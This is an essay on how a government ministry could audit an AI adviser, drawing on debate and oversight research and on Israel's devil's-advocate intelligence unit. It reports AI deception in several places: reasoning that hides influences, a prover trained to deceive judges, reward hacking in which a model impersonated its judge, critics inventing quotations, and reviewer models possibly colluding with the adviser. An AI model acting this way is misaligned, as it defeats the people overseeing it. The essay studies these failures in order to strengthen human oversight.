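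As training went on, people with little time became better at judging the solutions from the helpful rounds. When the researchers instead trained a model only to get correct answers, its solutions became harder to follow, and people made nearly twice as many mistakes judging them. So rewarding an adviser only for correct answers can make it harder to audit.

The model trained to write clearer solutions solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness. The method also produced a prover that was good at deceiving people, who became worse at judging the solutions from its dishonest rounds. The researchers could train both models only because they knew the right answer to every problem. A ministry could supply such answers for benefit calculations, but not for whether to close a border.

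### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An adviser can also write clear reasons that had little influence on its conclusion. This doesn't matter in mathematics, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on why the model wrote it. But a recommendation also contains judgements, such as which four moves to compare, and an official would like to know why the adviser made them.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out important influences on the answer. Anthropic's researchers tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Those models are now old,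 but recent ones still give unreliable reasons. Liu and Gao cite research in which models correctly identified security flaws but often supported their verdicts with invented or unverifiable reasoning. ChatGPT also replaced the faulty factorisation when Bastounis and colleagues had asked it only to translate the argument.

Written reasoning is more informative when a model can't do the task without it. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, found that models had much more trouble hiding what they were doing when the task was too hard to complete without writing out the steps. Officials who read an adviser's reasoning should therefore be more likely to catch it working through a complicated plan than favoring its maker, which takes no calculation. A more capable adviser could also do more of its work without writing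 anything down.

Auditors can test a reason the adviser gives by changing the fact behind it. If the adviser says it recommends renewal because moving would cost £5 million, they can give a fresh copy the same papers with that cost reduced to £2 million, so that switching costs £11 million and renewing £12 million. If the copy still recommends renewal, the cost of moving probably wasn't the deciding reason. They can test each of the adviser's reasons this way. Like the matched pairs that differ only in the supplier's name, this test works even when officials can't follow the adviser's reasoning, provided the adviser doesn't recognise it as a test.

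### Refusing advice that nobody can explain

A ministry that accepted only advice whose reasoning it could follow would sometimes turn down good advice. In 1847 the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis had staff on a maternity ward in Vienna wash their hands in a chlorine solution. The share of mothers who died fell from 18% in April to about 2% in June. The germ theory of disease came later, so Semmelweis had no explanation that satisfied other doctors, and many of them rejected the practice.

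Whether officials should follow recommendations that nobody can explain depends on how much a mistake would cost. Suppose an adviser makes 20 such recommendations a year. Each good one saves £10 million, each bad one costs £50 million, and 95% are good. Following all 20 gains £140 million a year on average, and refusing them gains nothing. Refusing would be better only if more than one in six were bad. If a bad recommendation could cost £1 billion, however, refusing would be better once about one in a hundred was bad, and a good record on small matters wouldn't show that bad recommendations were rarer than that.

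Officials can sometimes check advice without understanding it. The five physicists did this with Yang–Mills. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Yuen presumes that an OpenAI proof in his field is correct because it reportedly has a Lean version, though he finds the document describing the model's reasoning opaque. A hospital could have tested handwashing on one ward and counted the deaths. A ministry can run a small trial when a recommendation is inexpensive to carry out and reversible, as it could with the job centres' appointment systems.

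For decisions it can't reverse, the ministry could ask the adviser for the best option that officials can check. If the unexplained plan would save £10 million and the checkable one £8 million, insisting on the checkable plan costs £2 million, which is cheap insurance against a £1 billion mistake. But both estimates come from the adviser. It could steer officials towards the unexplained plan by overstating the savings as £100 million, or by presenting a poor alternative as the best checkable plan. To guard against this, the ministry could ask a rival company's system for its own best checkable plan. The real gap in savings will probably also widen as advisers improve, because more of the best plans will depend on reasoning that no official can follow. Ministers will then find the insurance harder to justify.

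## Israel's intelligence review unit and mandatory challenge by people

Before a minister follows advice that nobody can fully check, she could order someone to argue against it. Israel's military intelligence directorate, Aman, has employed people to do this kind of adversarial review for about fifty years. In September 2023 the head of its review unit warned that Hamas would soon start a confrontation. On 7 October Hamas attacked, killing about 1,200 people and abducting more than 250.

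### A unit whose job is to disagree

Aman created the unit after an earlier surprise attack on Israel, by Egypt and Syria on 6 October 1973. Bar-Joseph (2025), in *Between Two Failures*, explains that Aman alone was then responsible for the national assessment. Its leaders believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft able to strike Israeli air bases. They kept believing this even after spies supplied a record of the meeting where Egypt's president ordered preparations for war without those aircraft. When Egyptian forces massed at the Suez Canal, Aman called it an exercise.

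Hanauer and Connell (2024) report in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* that a commission of inquiry recommended a devil's advocate. Israelis call the unit Ifcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud that means "on the contrary". According to Kuperwasser (2007), in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*, the unit's mandate is to criticise Aman's assessments, write papers that argue against them, and write about sudden disasters that the defence establishment thinks unlikely. Its memos go directly to Aman's director and all major decision makers, so the analysts it criticises can't hold them back.

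Any other analyst could write a "different opinion" memo challenging her own department, but few did. Kuperwasser, who had run the research division that the unit criticised, suggests that the official assessment may already have included their views. Caution about their careers would explain the small number of memos equally well, although he says senior officers did not criticise people for writing them.

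By 2023 the unit was tiny. Hanauer and Connell put it at one civilian and a few reservists. All Israel News' *IDF implements radical changes in its intelligence branch after Oct 7 failures* puts it at two officers, who could review only the assessments of Aman's research division. That year, three authors with intelligence experience, to whom Aman's chief had given an award for creative thinking, published a history of the unit. They found that its effectiveness depended heavily on how much Aman's chief trusted its head, according to a review of the book, INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*.

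### Four warnings in a week

In September 2023, Aman, Israel's military intelligence directorate, believed that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza. The review unit's head argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because the Palestinian Authority, its rival, was recovering and Israel was moving closer to Saudi Arabia. He sent memos saying this to decision makers in the army and the government on 21 and 26 September. He also made the argument at Aman's annual strategic assessment on the 26th and to the head of Aman the next day. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* describes the December letter in which he gave this account. He wrote the letter after the attack, but others could check two of the four warnings because they were memos with many recipients.

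The unit head was right about what Hamas wanted, but his reported argument gave no date, place or method. Other people in Aman knew more about the method. Israel had obtained Hamas's plan for a mass assault, and a sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, warned that Hamas had practised it. A lieutenant colonel replied, "It sounds imaginary to me." Soldiers watching the border reported men with maps examining the ground near the fence, and a commander threatened one of the soldiers with a court-martial if she kept talking about "nonsense". The sergeant's evidence would have made the unit head's argument much stronger, but her work was outside the division he had authority to review.

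Delay did further damage. Israel National News' *Gaza intelligence officer's explosive defense revealed* (2026) reports, based on court filings, that officers scheduled a discussion of the sergeant's warning for after the Jewish holidays and did not invite her. Hanauer and Connell report that the head of the research division had drafted an emergency letter about the risk of attack by Iran, Hamas and Hezbollah. He also planned to send it after the holidays, but Hamas attacked on the last of them.

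TRT World's *Israel's army chief calls for 'systemic' probe into October 7 'failures'* reports that an expert committee appointed by the army later found that its units had held "high-quality and exceptional intelligence", and that the army had not acted on the warning. Bar's *7 October* (2024) reports that Unit 8200's commander sent his staff a letter two weeks before the attack, warning that the error of 1973 could recur. Bar-Joseph told Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, that many people inside Aman had given warnings in 1973 and its chief had ignored them, whereas in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong.

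Israelis disagree about the remedy. Aman has been enlarging the unit, extending its authority to the whole directorate and promoting its head to brigadier general. Hanauer and Connell doubt that any number of staff would have persuaded the leaders of 2023. Hertz, in *On Surprise, Framing and Intelligence Research*, calls the review department an artificial mechanism and wants every study to cover the full range of what an enemy might do. Shelah, in *The Question Is Not How the Room Looks but How People Talk in It*, blames a conformist culture that reorganisation alone won't change. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) gives more weight to politicians, whose priorities help explain which warnings they challenge or ignore. Dozens of intelligence reservists have since complained to the state comptroller that Aman still silences dissent, according to Ynetnews' *Israeli intelligence reservists allege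 IDF stuck in pre-October 7 mindset, demand accountability*.

One disaster can't settle that argument. Inquiries study the warnings that leaders ignored, and nobody seems to have counted how often the unit corrected a bad assessment and prevented a disaster. But the events of 2023 show that a duty to challenge guarantees little. Because of that duty, the right people received a written objection about two weeks before the attack, but they carried on as before. They may have discounted it because objecting was its author's job.

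### Real and assigned dissent

Experiments give some support to that last suspicion, but they also show that an assigned critic can help. Schwenk (1990) is a meta-analysis of laboratory studies. In a typical study, volunteers made business forecasts or chose a strategy after reading an expert's recommendation, and some also read a critique of the expert's assumptions. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise the result as showing that those exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision*, report that having the critic propose a rival plan also helps. Both methods worked better than unchallenged expert advice, which is what a ministry has if it never reviews its AI adviser.

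Nemeth and colleagues (2001) compared assigned critics with sincere ones in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*. One member of each group argued for a minority view. In some groups she believed it, and in the others everyone knew she had been assigned to play devil's advocate. Groups with an assigned advocate either did not know her real opinion, knew she agreed with what she was arguing, or knew she didn't. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced better solutions, and roughly 50% more of them, than groups in any of these three conditions. Knowing that the role was assigned weakened its effect, even when the advocate believed her case. In a related experiment by Nemeth's group, an assigned advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

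These experiments mostly measured how people thought, not whether they reached the right answer. De Dreu and Weingart cite a study of decisions by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, in which teams decided better when their members disagreed before the discussion. A ministry should therefore look for reviewers who really doubt the advice, although this is also risky.

When officials choose reviewers for their opinions, the review mostly reflects those opinions. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outsiders, known as Team B, write a rival assessment of Soviet strategic aims from the same intelligence as its own analysts. The organisers chose people who took a darker view of the Soviet Union than the agency did. Team B made one fair criticism, that the agency's analysts tended to assume Soviet leaders thought like Americans. But it also predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 500 Backfire bombers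 by early 1984, roughly twice the real number. When it found no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without using sound, it suggested that the system might already be in secret use.

In 2011 the CIA thought Osama bin Laden might be living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, but nobody had a clear picture of him. The CIA's lead analyst told President Obama the chance was about 95%, the agency's deputy director said 60%, and a team brought in to review the evidence went as low as 40%. Obama said it was about fifty-fifty and ordered the raid, and bin Laden was there. The review exposed a real disagreement but left Obama to combine the estimates himself.

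How to combine several people's probability estimates depends on what each person knew. If three people judged the same evidence and gave 95%, 60% and 40%, the average of 65% is a sensible answer. Separate evidence should count for more. Suppose two officials both start at 50%. One then finds evidence that moves her to 60% (odds of 1.5 to 1), and the other finds unrelated evidence that moves him to 80% (4 to 1). The combined odds are 1.5 × 4, or 6 to 1, which is 86%. A minister who gets three reviews of an AI adviser's forecast therefore needs to know where each reviewer's evidence came from. If all three read only the adviser's brief, their agreement with the forecast adds very little evidence that it is right.

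### Which decisions to review, and who should review them

American law already requires some challenge to intelligence analysis. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 required the director of national intelligence to make a person or body responsible for ensuring that agencies conduct alternative analysis, also called red-team analysis, "as appropriate". Directive 203 requires every analyst to consider alternatives. Neither the act nor the directive requires a president to answer an objection. Giving a duty to every analyst can also weaken it. Hanauer and Connell note that in 2011 the director abolished the post of national intelligence officer for warning, reasoning that every analyst was responsible for warning. They add that analysts get little or no training in it.

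A ministry should decide in advance which advice needs adversarial review. The high-stakes classes its audit office sets each January, such as military action and contracts over £100 million, are a good start, but they mostly cover decisions to act. Aman's mistake was to offer reassurance, which took effect without any minister having to sign anything. Review should therefore also cover advice that a serious danger needs no response. Once or twice a year, it should also cover the assumptions behind many smaller decisions.

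Suppose a health ministry's adviser says that a bird flu strain has a 1% chance of spreading among people this winter, so there is no need to reserve vaccine. Ten qualified officials get the laboratory reports and the question, but not the adviser's answer. Each privately records a probability and her reasons. The official whose estimate is furthest from the adviser's then reads the adviser's argument and writes the objection. She sincerely disagrees, and she was picked for her estimate rather than her politics. The most extreme of ten estimates will often be a mistake, but her job is only to make the case, and the minister also sees the other nine estimates.

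She also needs an argument clear enough to challenge. According to the Israeli history, analysts' claims were often too vague or mixed several arguments together. A ministry can require its adviser to state one claim at a time.

### Protecting the dissenter and answering her

People who disagree with their superiors also need protection. In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, as director of national intelligence, dismissed the two leaders of the National Intelligence Council, weeks after the council contradicted President Trump's claim that Venezuela's government directed a criminal gang. Her office accused them of politicising intelligence. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) describes a campaign of firings and revoked security clearances from which American intelligence staff are learning to keep quiet. The 2004 law gives analysts someone to approach about political pressure, but that person works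 in the director's own office.

Reviewers of an AI adviser would be safer if the national audit office employed them on fixed terms that no minister could cut short, but as outsiders they would hear less. Judging by the Israeli history, confrontation can shut reviewers out of the discussions where analysts form their views, so they end up criticising without knowing what people have already said. The ministry would have to guarantee them the same documents and access to the adviser as its own staff.

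It should also require a reply. Kuperwasser says who received the Israeli unit's memos but mentions no duty to answer them. A named official could have three days, including holidays, to reply in writing. She would say which of the reviewer's facts she disputes, what evidence would change her mind, and what the cheapest useful precaution would cost. She should write the reply herself, because the AI adviser could draft a persuasive one in seconds.

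The question about precautions matters most because it can make the argument over who is right unnecessary. A precaution is worth buying if

chance of the disaster > cost of the precaution / loss it would prevent

If reserving vaccine costs £2 million and would prevent £500 million of harm in an outbreak, it is worth doing when the chance of an outbreak is above 0.4%. The reviewer puts that chance at 15% and the adviser puts it at 1%, so the ministry should reserve the vaccine on either estimate. The adviser was wrong to dismiss the precaution even if its forecast was right. In Israel, too, a small precaution might have saved lives without anyone accepting the whole warning. Hanauer and Connell quote a battalion commander who said that with an hour's notice he would have closed the roads and had his soldiers equipped and in position.

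### When the adviser knows more than its challengers

The Israeli reviewers were already at a disadvantage against human analysts. According to the history, the unit had far fewer resources and less specialist knowledge than them, and the gap was widening as intelligence work became more technical and people trusted automation more. A reviewer who disputes a superhuman adviser's forecast itself will nearly always be wrong.

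A reviewer may still know things that the adviser doesn't. The soldiers on the Gaza border could see men digging holes by the fence, even though they had no special insight into Hamas's strategy. A reviewer in the health ministry can phone a vet who has stopped reporting sick birds because the form takes an hour to fill in. She can also notice that the adviser has answered the wrong question, for example by minimising the cost of vaccine when the minister cares most about keeping schools open. Facts that only the reviewer knows will become rarer as ministries connect their advisers to more of their records. Reviewers should be able to catch wrong questions for longer, because that depends on knowing what the minister wants, though an adviser that has worked with the minister for years may predict that better than a reviewer can.

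Repeated success also weakens the duty to challenge. A former Israeli intelligence officer writes in JNS's *I was caught by surprise on Oct. 7* that colleagues dismissed dissenters as tedious or unprofessional. Over the years they dropped basic checks as "too time-consuming", and without an obvious failure they had little reason to bring them back. Bar-Joseph notes that in September 2022 Aman's chief publicly predicted at least five years of quiet in Gaza.

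Some of these successes were luck. In April 1973 Israel's best sources warned that Egypt would attack in mid-May. No attack came, and Aman's leaders became more confident that Egypt was deterred. The warning had been accurate, but Egypt postponed the war because Syria asked for more time. So before a ministry counts a challenge as a failure, it should investigate why the predicted disaster didn't happen.

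Even a careful minister could close a useful review unit. Suppose each challenge costs £100,000, and finding a serious fault saves £50 million. She thinks there is a 50% chance that her reviewers are useful, meaning that they find a serious fault in one challenge in 20, and a 50% chance that they never find one. After 45 challenges without a serious fault, she should put the chance that they are useful at 9%. The next challenge is still worth about £226,000 on average. After 62 challenges without one, the next is worth slightly less than it costs, so on her figures she should stop. Useful reviewers would find nothing in 62 challenges only about one time in 24.

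Suppose the adviser is better, so useful reviewers would find a fault in only one challenge in 200. By the same reasoning, she should stop after 81 failures, but even useful reviewers would fail that many times in a row two times in three. If she relied on the record alone, she would usually close a unit worth keeping.

Planted errors would give an official a second record by which to judge the review unit. If the unit did well at catching them, she would have a reason to keep funding it even through a long run of good advice from the AI.

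## AI debate experiments and review by a rival model

A ministry that can't find enough people able to challenge its AI adviser could ask a second AI system to do it. That system could read everything the adviser has read and raise objections within minutes, without putting a career at risk. But officials who couldn't judge the first system's advice would then have two conflicting pieces of advice to judge.

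In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a contest to help people judge AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A person who knows less than either system then decides which one gave the most useful true information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Irving and colleagues conjecture that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this contest, but they acknowledge that only experiments can show where that is true.

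"AI Safety via Debate" compares debate with Go. A novice can't tell whether a program's move is good, but she can let the program play on against a copy of itself and count the score at the end. The paper mainly proposes that developers use debate in training, rewarding the winner so that honest argument becomes the best strategy. A ministry can't retrain its adviser, but it can stage a debate about a recommendation.

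### A debate about a software contract

In the earlier example of the finance ministry's software contract, the adviser recommends renewing for £12 million because switching would cost £9 million plus £5 million for the move. A second system argues for switching, on the grounds that the £5 million is the average of the four most expensive of nine earlier moves. The other five cost £1 million on average, so the average for all nine is about £2.8 million, and switching would cost about £11.8 million.

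The adviser replies that the five cheap moves all involved small offices. The second system names two of the five departments and points out that both are larger than the ministry. An official can check this by looking up the two departments' staff numbers and moving bills, even though she didn't know about the five cheap moves and never had to work out what a move should cost.

The debate followed one line of argument and left out everything else about the contract, as Irving and colleagues intended. Under their rules, a debater that abandons its argument for a new one loses. If the adviser had answered the list of nine moves by bringing up the rival's security record, the official should have treated that as conceding the point about cost. She also needs access to the decisive facts, because if only the adviser could see the bills, the two systems would just be contradicting each other.

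Debate can also reduce a large question to a small one. Suppose the adviser gives a total for a department's million payments last year, and its opponent says the total is wrong. The adviser has to give a subtotal for each half of the list, and the official checks that the two add up to the total. The opponent says which half is wrong, and they split that half in the same way. After 20 rounds they are arguing about one payment, which the official can check against the invoice.

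Irving and colleagues give a similar example about counting prime numbers. They prove that, with perfect players, a judge limited to quick calculations could settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which includes perfect play in many board games. Without a debate, she could check only answers that are quick to verify once supplied. The proof allowed the honest side an enormous amount of computation, but *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) later presented versions in which the honest side needs far less.

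### Judges who had not read the story

The first experiments with language models gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), models debated questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The judge was either a person or a weaker model. For comparison, a single "consultant" argued for one of the two answers, right or wrong, while the judge asked questions. Both kinds of judge did better with debate than with a consultant, and people did better than models.

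Some of the benefit probably came from quotation, since a judge who can't read the story learns a lot when a debater quotes the right passage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that the advantage weakens when the judge can see the passage too. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested AI judges on mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images. When the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

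Government advice depends on both documents and predictions. If an AI adviser has read 4,000 pages that the official hasn't, a rival model can help her a great deal by quoting the relevant page. The rival helps her less if both models quote the same page and disagree about what will happen next.

The format of the debate also matters. Early experiments with only one or two rounds found no significant benefit from debate. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got better results with human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They think this was partly because the judge could ask questions and decide when to end the debate.

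### People judging a recent model

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the most useful recent test for officials, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people online and used Claude Opus 4.5, a strong model from late 2025, for both debaters. The debates covered ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as supersonic airliners. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate with three short turns per side, and chose again. About half the people began with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed.

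| How people judged | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, after questioning one consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Alone, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Majority vote, after a debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence, after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |

All three gains from debate were statistically significant. The consultant, who resembles an adviser answering an official's questions, made people more confident but no more accurate.

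The final scores are still low, since guessing would give 50%. The people who read debates alone also started ten points behind those who questioned a consultant. The first group had only about 90 people and the second about 80, so the nine-point difference between their final scores could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and did not have outside experts verify them.

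Voting helped more than discussion in small groups, after which people's accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Judgments that people rated at least 85 out of 100 for confidence were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgments were that confident. A ministry could therefore have several officials read the same debate separately and record their verdicts and confidence before they discuss it.

It shouldn't let those verdicts overrule a strong adviser. If the adviser is wrong once in a hundred recommendations, officials who back the right side in 65% of debates would reject about 53 good recommendations for every bad one they caught. The debate may be more useful for the facts it gives them to check, such as the five missing bills, than for the verdict.

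### Critics that learn to win

Officials will also be tempted to use AI systems as judges. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, AI judges started with much higher scores than people because they already knew many of the answers. Debate had mixed effects on them, raising GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%. The drop could be due to chance.

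Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a weaker AI judge. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a second model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution, and the judge ruled on it. The critic improved the judge's rulings in three of five combinations of models, mostly by making it approve fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions. The judge also checked much less after a critic had responded, and treated the criticism as testimony to summarise.

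Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but a ministry can test for both conditions before it relies on a reviewer. It can plant errors in verified briefs and see whether the reviewer catches more of them than officials do alone. It can also record whether officials open the sources behind an objection or just repeat it. Elasky and colleagues found that further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so one independent critique may be enough.

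Training a critic to win can make it dishonest, but training one alongside a model can also help a judge stay accurate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without an opponent, the model learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included text in which it impersonated the judge or a critic. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7%, up from 72.6% without one. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

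But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. Limiting objections to at most 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the judge was weaker, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no difference by the end of training, because only winning earned a reward. Kenton and colleagues think critics will learn to exploit judges unless developers restrict them.

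An official who receives an objection from a rival system should check the quotations in the objection before checking its logic. The ministry should also ask the system's maker whether it trained the system to persuade.

### Arguments too long to refute

Debate has a deeper problem if the honest side can't find the lie. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported on experiments in which people debated physics questions. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) recounts that in those experiments, the side with the wrong answer could build a long, complicated argument that the honest side couldn't rebut briefly. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

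Suppose a very large number is the product of two primes that nobody can find in a reasonable time. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater says the number is prime, divides the possible factors into 300 ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which. It will probably lose if the rules require it to pick a false claim to attack.

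A policy argument can work the same way. An adviser might justify a £2 billion flood barrier with 300 linked estimates, each of which looks reasonable. Its opponent may have evidence that similar barriers have prevented far less damage than the adviser predicts, but be unable to find the faulty estimate.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules to deal with this. One side, the prover, still breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other side, the estimator, no longer has to pick out the false one and instead gives a probability that each claim is true. If it thinks that about one claim in 300 is false but can't tell which, it can give each a probability of 299 in 300. If the claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is

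(299/300)³⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

so the argument hasn't established its conclusion. An estimator could abuse this by giving low probabilities to sound claims as well, so the protocol gives out rewards in every round to make accurate probabilities the best strategy.

The guarantee assumes that the two sides have roughly comparable abilities. If the prover could tell which claim was false and the estimator couldn't, the prover could exploit the difference. The guarantee also assumes that the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't reverse its conclusion. Many government decisions are close enough to violate this second assumption. In the software contract, renewing and switching cost the same if the move costs £3 million, so a small error could change the answer.

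The result is a theorem about idealised players, but a ministry can apply the idea. If a reviewer can't find a flaw in a 300-step argument, officials should ask the reviewer to estimate how likely the whole argument is to be right and explain the estimate. They should also ask the adviser for a shorter argument, or compare the argument's conclusion with what similar projects achieved.

### As the adviser pulls ahead

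If the adviser is superhuman, the official judging the debate is much weaker than both sides. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how quickly oversight fails as that gap grows. It rates models with Elo scores, as used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below her opponent can expect to win about 9% of the available points.

Engels and colleagues measured how models of different strengths performed in four games, then calculated how likely oversight was to succeed in a chain where a trusted model checks a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model that checks the next. With a gap of 400 points in general ability, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a game about finding hidden enemies), 10.0% in a game about backdoors in computer code and 9.4% in a war game. All four rates fell when the system under oversight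 was stronger.

These figures come from a theoretical model fitted to games, and officials may have advantages that the games leave out, such as being able to make phone calls and take a month to decide. Debate was clearly the best of the four games, but oversight still failed almost half the time. If a ministry puts a trusted AI judge between its officials and a superhuman adviser, the gap in ability is smaller at each step, but each added step can also fail.

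### Reviewers that share the adviser's mistakes

A second AI system is useful only if it can recognise the adviser's mistakes, but it often makes the same ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

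Models from different companies can make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the two had no publicly known connection. More accurate models made more similar errors, as did models with shared characteristics. Go programs also shared a weakness in judging rings of stones.

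Shared mistakes can make review much less effective. Suppose an adviser makes ten mistakes in 1,000 recommendations, and a reviewer would catch 90% of the mistakes it doesn't share. If the reviewer shares none of them, about one gets through. If it shares six, it misses those six and catches most of the other four, so between six and seven get through on average. As advisers and reviewers become more accurate, they make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes tend to overlap more.

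A ministry can use its held-out questions to measure how often the adviser and the rival model make the same mistakes. If each question has four options and the wrong ones are equally tempting, two independent systems that are both wrong should choose the same option about a third of the time. If they do so 87% of the time, their agreement is weak evidence that an answer is correct.

Mixing models may help when AI judges discuss a case. Carro and colleagues put seven AI judges on a panel and counted how often those in the minority switched sides. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, minority judges switched 16.5% of the time when they were right and 8.6% when they were wrong. On panels of different models, they switched 11.1% of the time when right and 27.8% when wrong, so discussion moved the panel towards the truth. The judges on the mixed panels also had varied fictional backgrounds,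 which may explain part of the difference.

A reviewer model from the adviser's own maker might also collude with the adviser. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 helps to monitor Agent-5 and is secretly on its side. Two copies of one model could collude without communicating, since a reviewer that recognised the other copy's writing could raise minor objections and leave out the serious one.

Debate training discourages this, because a debater that stays silent about its opponent's lie gives up an easy win. But training can reward an objection only if the model raises it, so two copies that never expose each other might never discover that doing so wins debates. Kenton and colleagues ran a mild test by instructing the solver to give wrong answers and the critic to mislead the judge. Training still taught the solver to give correct answers, but the critic kept inventing errors when the judge was weak.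 They left the study of models that have learned to deceive, rather than been instructed to, for future work.

Auditors can test reviewers more directly by planting omissions in briefs. Suppose a reviewer from the adviser's maker notices 85 of 100 omissions that benefit nobody, but only 55 of 100 equally obvious ones that benefit the maker. If a rival's reviewer notices about 85 of each, the first reviewer is probably protecting its maker. The rival has the opposite incentive, since it could win the contract if the ministry loses faith in the adviser. The auditors should therefore also give the rival's reviewer sound briefs and count how many faults it invents.

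### Advice that has no agreed answer

Most of these experiments used questions with known answers. Ministers also ask questions whose answers nobody can grade as right or wrong, such as which of two research programmes to fund. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested AI judgment on such a question by asking models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with those preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, which was narrowly distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. The other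 models' rates, which went as low as about 41%, were not distinguishable from chance.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, a model's score can easily be off by ten points, so the test can't reliably rank one model above another.

The experts' judgment is also an unreliable standard. Before discussion, one researcher's preferences matched those of others only 53% of the time. The researchers had about six minutes per proposal, and a reader of *TASTE* objected on LessWrong that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. After discussion, agreement was 68% when the researcher was strongly confident, but only 49% overall. As with the people who judged debates, confidence was more informative than discussion alone.

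The models also had faults that no expert would defend. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. A ministry can easily check for this by asking for every comparison in both orders, and it can discard any preference that reverses.

The test will be less useful for a superhuman reviewer. A score of 60% could mean that the reviewer has poor judgment or that it sees merits in proposals that the experts missed, and the research itself might take years to show who was right.

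For now, a ministry shouldn't count an AI reviewer's overall preference as an audit when a question has no agreed answer. The reviewer can still find problems that officials can check, such as a missing cost, a misquoted study or a forecast that contradicts an earlier one. Suppose the adviser recommends one of two research programmes and a rival model recommends the other. If the rival's review identifies a failed trial from 2024 that the adviser left out, an official can look up the trial. If the review says only that the other programme is more promising, the minister learns that the two systems disagree but must still use her own judgment to choose.
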